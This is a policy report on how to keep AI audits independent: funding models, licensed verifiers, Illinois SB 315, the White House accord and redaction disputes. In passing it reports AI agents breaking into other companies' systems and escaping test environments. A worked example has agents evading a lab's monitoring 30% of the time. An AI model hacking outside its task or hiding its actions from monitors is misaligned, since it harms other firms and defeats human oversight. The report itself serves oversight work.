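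Arthur Andersen had an additional conflict because it earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act and later rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Commission wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront, so that an agency would be paid even if the bank disliked its rating.

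These reforms dealt with consulting and supervision, but companies still hired and paid their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. It is hard to measure how much more honest the rules made audits because they covered listed companies across the United States, leaving no obvious comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

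Auditors have some reason to protect their reputations, since Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. A fine that small would deter few auditors, though FTX wasn't a listed company, so the case is weak evidence of how well Sarbanes-Oxley works.

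### Ways to pay for AI audits

AI evaluators are currently funded by donations, which METR relies on, and by fees from labs, which Apollo Research charges. The table compares donations with six alternatives. Real systems could combine several of these options.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | The lab, if the work needs inside access | Foundations and individuals | Large donors, including any who own lab shares; the lab, through access |
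| Pooled fund | The fund | Labs, voluntarily | Labs that threaten to stop contributing |
| Levy on developers | The body that runs the levy, if the law gives it that power | Labs, by law | Legislators who set the rate; labs that lobby them |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, preferably by lot | Labs, through a fixed fee or common pool | Politicians who control the regulator; labs that lobby it |
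| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | Politicians; the lab, if access is voluntary |
| Insurer as payer | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Labs that can switch insurers |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the lab, from a licensed list | Usually the lab | The lab, by switching verifiers; the licensing authority |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

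Under this plan, an assessor wouldn't depend on one lab for its next contract. The fund would still depend on the labs, because contributions would be voluntary and a company that disliked the assessors could leave. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, which the labs founded, to start the fund. A compulsory levy would stop labs from leaving, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a large expansion of auditing. But even with a levy, if each lab could still pick its auditor and send the bill to the fund, auditors would compete to please labs much as they do now.

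Insurers have an unusually direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices. Boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to estimate the risk and small enough for them to cover the losses. An AI disaster could cost more than an insurer has, leaving the insurer to bear only part of the loss. An insurer also has little reason to look for harms that its policy excludes. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause, so that developers have a reason to buy broader cover.

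A public institute doesn't need to win clients and can handle secrets that a lab wouldn't give to a private firm. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, recommends that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could do other work under public supervision.

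Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Two of the paper's many authors work for a company that insures AI systems.

Changing who pays an auditor doesn't by itself give the auditor access, because a lab with no duty to cooperate could still turn away one chosen by a fund.

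### The case for licensed verifiers

US lawmakers have shown most interest in licensed private verifiers. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark developed the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations.

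Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods than a government department would, including methods that use AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their work in the hope that rival organisations will discover new ways to govern with AI. To guard against leniency, the 2020 paper proposes that any regulator that misses the government's targets should lose its licence, so that regulators compete on price and technique but not on how well they protect the public.

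Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, promotes a voluntary version. Under it, AI companies would undergo verification to earn a trusted signal and greater legal certainty, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI labs. Its *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* lists Hadfield as a senior adviser.

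The case for independent auditing became more urgent after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) pointed out that the public knew about the incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic didn't notice for months that its models had broken into other companies' systems, and found out when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield argue that a steady market for verification would draw engineers and auditors out of the labs and give insurers an independent basis for judging AI risks, which they currently lack.

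The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of a California bill on independent verifiers, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law doesn't require any company to hire a verifier. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under this rule, as under Apollo's policy on fees, verifiers still hope to be hired again.

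### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Scholl, an economist by training, thinks labs would pass over a verifier that did more than the legal minimum and choose a faster, cheaper competitor. In many markets customers push for stricter checks, since someone buying a building doesn't want it to burn down. But some AI customers might prefer a lightly checked product, seeing it as having more useful features, because other people would bear much of the harm if it caused a disaster.

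He also objects that Fathom dropped one of Hadfield and Clark's safeguards. In their version, a private regulator could fine a company and still keep it as a client. If a verifier's only serious penalty is to refuse certification, it loses income whenever it uses that penalty.

Much depends on whether a government could tell a good verifier from a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs under a strict verifier have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and labs under a lenient one have a 5% chance. The lenient verifier would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. A government that waited for a catastrophe before revoking a licence would usually have no reason to act, and could act only after the harm was done. Credit rating agencies benefited from a similar delay between lenient ratings and the losses that exposed them. A government could learn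 faster from smaller failures, such as agents escaping a test environment, if labs had to report them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that was still in committee in September, tries to strengthen the threat by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the lab failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing, but also a reason to list every conceivable problem, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

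Fathom supports the bill because verifiers could improve their methods and would lose their licences if their work didn't hold up. The bill would also make verifiers report their funding sources and show that they were independent of the AI industry. But labs would choose and pay a separate group of auditors, who would check whether the labs were following their own published safety frameworks. Neither the lab nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, though the auditor would still have an interest in being rehired.

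Random assignment would stop labs from choosing the most lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests that he overstates this. Its auditors couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year the most accurate could earn 50% more than the least accurate. An AI regulator could give more assignments, or better pay, to verifiers who found more of the planted faults. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator, but only on the abilities it could test, so they might neglect the rest.

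### The shortage of auditors

Freedman and Hadfield say that specialist evaluators, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, so a lack of technical talent isn't the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They think the field could probably provide basic audits for most leading developers, but couldn't immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most rigorous kind. These views are compatible, since a field can have the right skills but too few people. METR's difficulty in hiring despite its new donations suggests that money alone won't fix the shortage quickly.

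A shortage of qualified auditors weakens most of the designs in the table. Choosing an auditor at random helps little if only two are qualified, and a lab could often guess which would come next. Labs required to change auditors regularly would run out of new ones within a few years. A regulator would also hesitate to revoke the licence of one of three competent verifiers, as governments have hesitated to put large accounting firms out of business. The auditors might realise this and work less carefully.

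Public institutes would compete for the same people. *Public vs Private Bodies* estimates that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of government employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. A single institute of that size could hire much of the existing field.

Regulators could make better use of scarce experts by giving simpler work to others. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated measurements with standard equipment and didn't need to write full audits. Similarly, university researchers could rerun an AI auditor's tests while the few people who understand a lab's internal systems concentrated on examining them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would monitor whether there are enough verifiers, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

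### Political pressure on public money

Governments have their own interests in AI. A government may want its country's labs to beat foreign competitors, or already use their models in its ministries and armed forces. The UK AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million, and its American counterpart has much less. An evaluator that depends on government funding might worry about embarrassing a minister for the same reasons that METR might worry about embarrassing a lab.

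Freedman argues that private verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl calls this fanciful, and points out that evidence of vaccines' safety hasn't kept them out of political fights. Licensing also gives the government a new way to put pressure on verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would grant and revoke licences. An administration close to a lab could threaten the licences of verifiers who criticised that lab, and one hostile to a lab could favour verifiers who were likely to fail it. The bill's expert panels would only advise on these decisions.

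A levy that went directly to auditors, at a rate fixed for several years, would be harder to use as a threat than an annual budget, though legislators could still repeal it. Funding from several governments and foundations would also help, because an auditor could then lose one funder and keep working.

Gujarat's audits had a different protection, a court order. The state government wanted to promote industry, and companies went to court to try to abolish the audit requirement, but the High Court, which had ordered the audits, refused to drop them. Needing the court's permission also slowed reform. The regulator's leaders approved the researchers' changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court to allow them.

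## Which standards and laws protect the independence of AI audits?

A court order protected Gujarat's audits from companies that wanted to abolish them. Most outside evaluations of AI labs are done under a contract that the lab can decline to renew, so evaluators depend heavily on the contract's terms. Laws have begun to add duties that labs can't negotiate away. Illinois goes furthest, requiring yearly audits from 2028.

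### What an agreement can protect

| Safeguard | Pressure it answers | Who offers or proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and access agreed before testing | The lab drops a question once the answers look bad | OpenAI, as a general principle |
| Evaluator's control of methods and conclusions | The lab picks an easy test or rewrites the verdict | Anthropic, for evaluators it already knows; OpenAI, in principle |
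| Publication deadline | The lab holds criticism back until a model is on sale | METR proposes prompt publication; Illinois sets 30 days |
| Redaction categories defined in advance | The lab calls any embarrassing fact confidential | Anthropic, for METR; Illinois |
| Disclosure of redactions | Readers take a gap for a clean result | Both labs, in most recent agreements; Illinois |
| Neutral referee for disputes | The lab judges its own redactions | Neither lab has announced one |
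| Private staff interviews | Employees keep quiet in front of an observer | METR proposes them |
| Ban on shares in the audited company | A kind report makes the auditor richer | Illinois, for the audit firm |
| Recusal | An auditor has shares in the lab, or a friend or spouse there | Apollo Research, for staff with financial interests |
| Waiting period before changing sides | An auditor wants to please a future employer | Brundage and colleagues |

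Setting an audit's scope early can help or hurt the evaluator. In September 2026 OpenAI said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such an agreement stops a lab from withdrawing an awkward question halfway through, but it also restricts an evaluator who finds a worse problem elsewhere. The seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation, for example, left no room to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. An agreement could set a minimum that the lab must show and still let the auditor add questions.

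Deadlines matter more in AI than in accounting because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A lab that delayed a critical report for three months could truthfully reply that the report described a system it no longer used. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

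Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction. Mikita Balesni, for instance, helped found Apollo Research and later worked at OpenAI, which Apollo now evaluates. But in a field with only a few hundred specialists, a long ban would leave some of the best-qualified people idle. A narrower rule would waste less expertise by letting former lab employees work as auditors immediately but keeping them off audits of their old employer for a year or two.

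None of these safeguards obliges a lab to sign another agreement. In their open letter, more than 200 researchers asked for protection from retaliation, which is difficult to write into a contract. A lab can promise not to cut off access during a project, but it can still let the agreement expire without explaining why.

### Brundage's rules and four levels of assurance

A January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage proposes making many of these safeguards standard across the industry. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Under the proposals in Brundage's paper, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would prevent labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls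 for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US Congress created after Enron collapsed. This nonprofit body would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation. Labs would get a structured chance to correct factual errors in a draft, but not to influence its conclusions.

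The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for advanced AI generally.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information, so it relies less on the company's statements. It also looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
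- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper treats independence and assurance as separate requirements because an auditor can have one without the other. An auditor with deep access might find a serious fault and still describe it gently to win the next contract, so a high assurance level doesn't prove candour. Even an auditor with no conflicts can't get past level 1 if the lab shows it very little.

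### METR's proposal and the case for publishing evidence

METR's October 2026 proposal is mainly about what the public gets to learn, so METR requests private interviews, prompt publication and disclosure of limits, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises. METR also proposes that evaluators who run their own experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to much the same code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work, such as training code and simulation tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this part of the proposal to show how far OpenAI's November terms fell short.

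Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that auditing is the right model yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good scores may only mean that the company trained the model to do well on the test. Accountants can certify a company's books because they agree on what counts as revenue, but an AI auditor who certified a model as safe would be offering a personal judgement, which outsiders couldn't use to develop better standards.

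One view is that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible and let other experts argue about it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* criticizes current norms for making evaluators justify in advance every piece of information they want to share, and favors labs being open about their research in general. That openness would make it much easier to design and enforce rules for AI, but it would also give competitors and hostile governments the labs' methods.

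Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research show why the independence of audits matters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried about such progress, said the debate most needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", and neither could use the report to persuade the other.

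### How much access does an auditor need?

Contracts often treat access as a single scale, from querying a model to inspecting its internal parameters. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether more access always helps. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks to do three auditing tasks. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

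The first task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, and the auditor had to spot the switch. Deep access was decisive for this task. In the third task, auditors looked for lies by four large language models. Seeing one layer of a model's internal activity gave most of the benefit, and seeing more didn't always help auditors detect unfamiliar kinds of lie.

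These results suggest that auditors need deeper access when they distrust the company than when they only want to measure the model. In a fairness audit, an evaluator might accept less access in exchange for more free queries, but that would be a bad trade if the lab might be tampering with the evidence. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a lab's best model.

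Technology may also reduce the secrecy that labs and evaluators have to negotiate over. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini in a pilot where Google couldn't see the prompts and AVERI couldn't see the model's parameters. Evaluators normally have to send their test questions to the developer's servers, which lets the developer prepare for later tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the pilot relied on hardware that could prove which program it was running, and on limited redactions to the code. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. The method protects the contents of a test but doesn't determine who may choose the auditor or publish the result.

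### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside body must be "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".

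Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply. The companies are to develop standards together. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the reports.

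In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027 to review their compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make it easier to check whether a company kept its promise, but they leave little time to negotiate. Six large companies need auditors from the same small group by the end of the year, so an evaluator that insists on strong publication rights could lose the work to one that signs quickly.

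A company could meet the accord's wording by paying a consultancy to test one part of its monitoring and show the results only to its directors. The accord still gives outsiders something to hold companies to, and it says lawmakers may eventually want to codify its steps.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois goes much further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied.

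| Question | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| Who may audit? | A third party with "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not on terms that depend on the audit's results |
| Which ties does it ban? | Neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party" |
| What must the auditor see? | "All materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes |
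| What must the auditor report? | Whether the developer "has substantially complied", any material deviations, the state of its internal controls, and the audit's methods |
| What must the developer publish? | A summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", within 30 days of receiving it |

The report must also name everyone involved in the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Readers will therefore know whom to question.

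The developer still chooses its auditor, and the Act has no rule on rotation or waiting periods, so an auditor may want to be hired again the next year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the lab would clearly break the rule against such interests. A court might have to decide whether Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools or METR's free use of labs' models also counts.

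The auditor's right to see "materials" doesn't clearly include a right to interview staff in private. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a finding months later.

The audit checks compliance with the Act, mainly whether a lab has written and followed its own framework. The framework must cover certain topics, such as the risks of using models inside the company, but the lab decides what to promise on each, so a lab that promises less than its competitors could pass more easily. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified who could audit, what audits should include and how auditors would protect company information, partly to answer concerns from Anthropic. Daniel Didech, a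 state representative, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

A company that fails to commission an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to fall under the audit rule, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state attorney general can bring a case. An evaluator or a member of the public therefore can't sue over a suppressed finding.

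A developer could eventually follow federal rules instead of Illinois's if the state designated them as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because it has no audit standard and no penalties.

### California, New York and the EU

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California does require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by saying it used none. If it names an evaluator, readers can at least ask that evaluator what it was free to publish. Illinois has a similar disclosure rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

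SB 53's incident-reporting duty also gives outside assessors less information than they might expect. Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, because the law requires reports only of narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Illinois uses a similar definition. An auditor in Illinois could probably find that a company had met its reporting duties even in a year when its agents broke into another firm's systems.

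Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

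The Act itself gives regulators a stronger power. The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a company that refuses access. The company doesn't choose those experts. Among these laws, this power comes closest to grade 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, but the Commission decides when to use it, and the Act doesn't require these evaluations every year.

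### A dispute over evidence

Suppose a lab promises in its published framework that its monitoring will catch at least 95% of attempts by AI agents to hide what they are doing. An evaluator plants 200 such attempts, and the monitoring catches 140, or 70%. The draft report includes this result, ten transcripts and a description of the software setting that let the agents avoid detection. The lab asks the evaluator to remove all the evidence and publish only a sentence saying that the monitoring "could be improved".

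An attacker could use the setting, so the lab has a good reason to withhold it until the lab has fixed it. The lab has a weaker case for withholding all ten transcripts, since the evaluator could cut the sensitive lines. An attacker would learn very little from the 70% figure, but releasing it would embarrass the lab most. One source told Reuters that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

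| Rules | What the evaluator could publish | Who decides about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms for Apollo | Its conclusion, and how the redactions affect it | OpenAI may seek to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Its conclusion, and whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Anthropic, within categories agreed in advance |
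| Anthropic's lowest tier | Only what Anthropic approves | Anthropic |
| METR's proposal | A prompt assessment that discloses redactions and limits on access | The developer may still redact, but the evaluator can tell readers |
| White House accord | Whatever its contract allows | The company, unless the contract gives the evaluator a say |
| EU code of practice | Whatever its contract allows | Usually the company; the Commission can investigate for itself |
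| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever its contract allows, but the developer must publish the report | The developer, on grounds listed in the Act |
| California and New York | Whatever its contract allows | The company, unless the contract gives the evaluator a say |

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wouldn't clearly settle this dispute, because the lab also has a security reason for its request. Apollo could write that the monitoring fell well short of the promised rate and that readers couldn't check this because OpenAI had removed the transcripts.

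METR would have a stronger position at Anthropic if the agreed categories were narrow, and it could dispute any redaction in public. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier might be unable to publish even the vague sentence.

The Illinois Act would protect an auditor's finding better than the evidence behind it. A result of 70% where the lab promised 95% looks like a material deviation from the lab's framework, so the auditor would have to report it. The lab could redact only what was necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It would have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed. The lab could also break the Act's ban on misleading statements if its summary claimed that the monitoring worked as promised.

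But the lab would apply these tests itself. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general would receive the redacted report, and any copy they requested would be subject to the same redactions. The Act elsewhere refers to unredacted reports in their possession, so lawmakers seem to have expected them to obtain some, but the Act doesn't say how. The lab must keep an unredacted copy, which would be useful if the attorney general sued.

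A neutral referee could settle the dispute more quickly. The contract could let a security expert whom both sides trust read the full report and rule on each redaction within, say, ten working days. In this case the referee would probably withhold the setting until the lab had fixed it, shorten the transcripts and keep the 70%. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation body, which could supply referees. They also want auditors to give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that someone with authority over the lab's managers sees the parts withheld from the public.

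### When disclosing a conflict isn't enough

Readers can't correct for some conflicts of interest even when they are disclosed. If an audit firm owned shares in the lab, disclosure wouldn't tell readers how much the shares had softened the report. Illinois therefore bans audit firms from having such interests, but it only requires individual auditors to disclose theirs. An employee with a large personal holding could apparently work on an audit as long as the report mentioned it. Apollo's own policy is stricter and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work involving that company.

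Family ties are harder to ban in a small field. Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and METR evaluates OpenAI. The marriage doesn't mean that either has acted improperly. But recusing Cotra from METR's work on OpenAI would protect METR's reports better than disclosing the marriage, because a reader who knew about it still couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular sentence.

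How much a conflict matters also depends on what the report concludes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk. An independent evaluator flags 80% of high-risk models, while one that depends on the lab flags only 50%. Both flag 5% of low-risk models. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives the following probabilities.

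| Report | From an independent evaluator | From a dependent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | 83% likely to be right | 66% likely to be right |
| "The risk is high" | 94% likely to be right | 91% likely to be right |

An evaluator's dependence on a lab weakens a reassuring report much more than a critical one. The evaluator might have written the same reassuring report about a dangerous model, but it had a reason not to write a critical one, so a critical report remains believable. If an evaluator's donors rewarded alarming results, its critical reports could be the less believable ones.

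Readers can use disclosure to choose which column to use, but nobody knows the real numbers. Published evidence helps more because other experts can check the finding without guessing how candid the evaluator was. In the dispute over monitoring, a regulator could reasonably act on the evaluator's conclusion even without the transcripts. If the evaluator had instead found that the monitoring worked well, and the lab had removed the supporting evidence, the regulator would have a much weaker basis for acting on that conclusion.

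Disclosure also does little about a lab's choice of evaluator. A report can state that the lab chose the evaluator, but readers can't compare it with the report a harsher evaluator would have written. Labs could make the effect of that choice easier to judge by publishing which evaluators they turned down and what terms they offered them.
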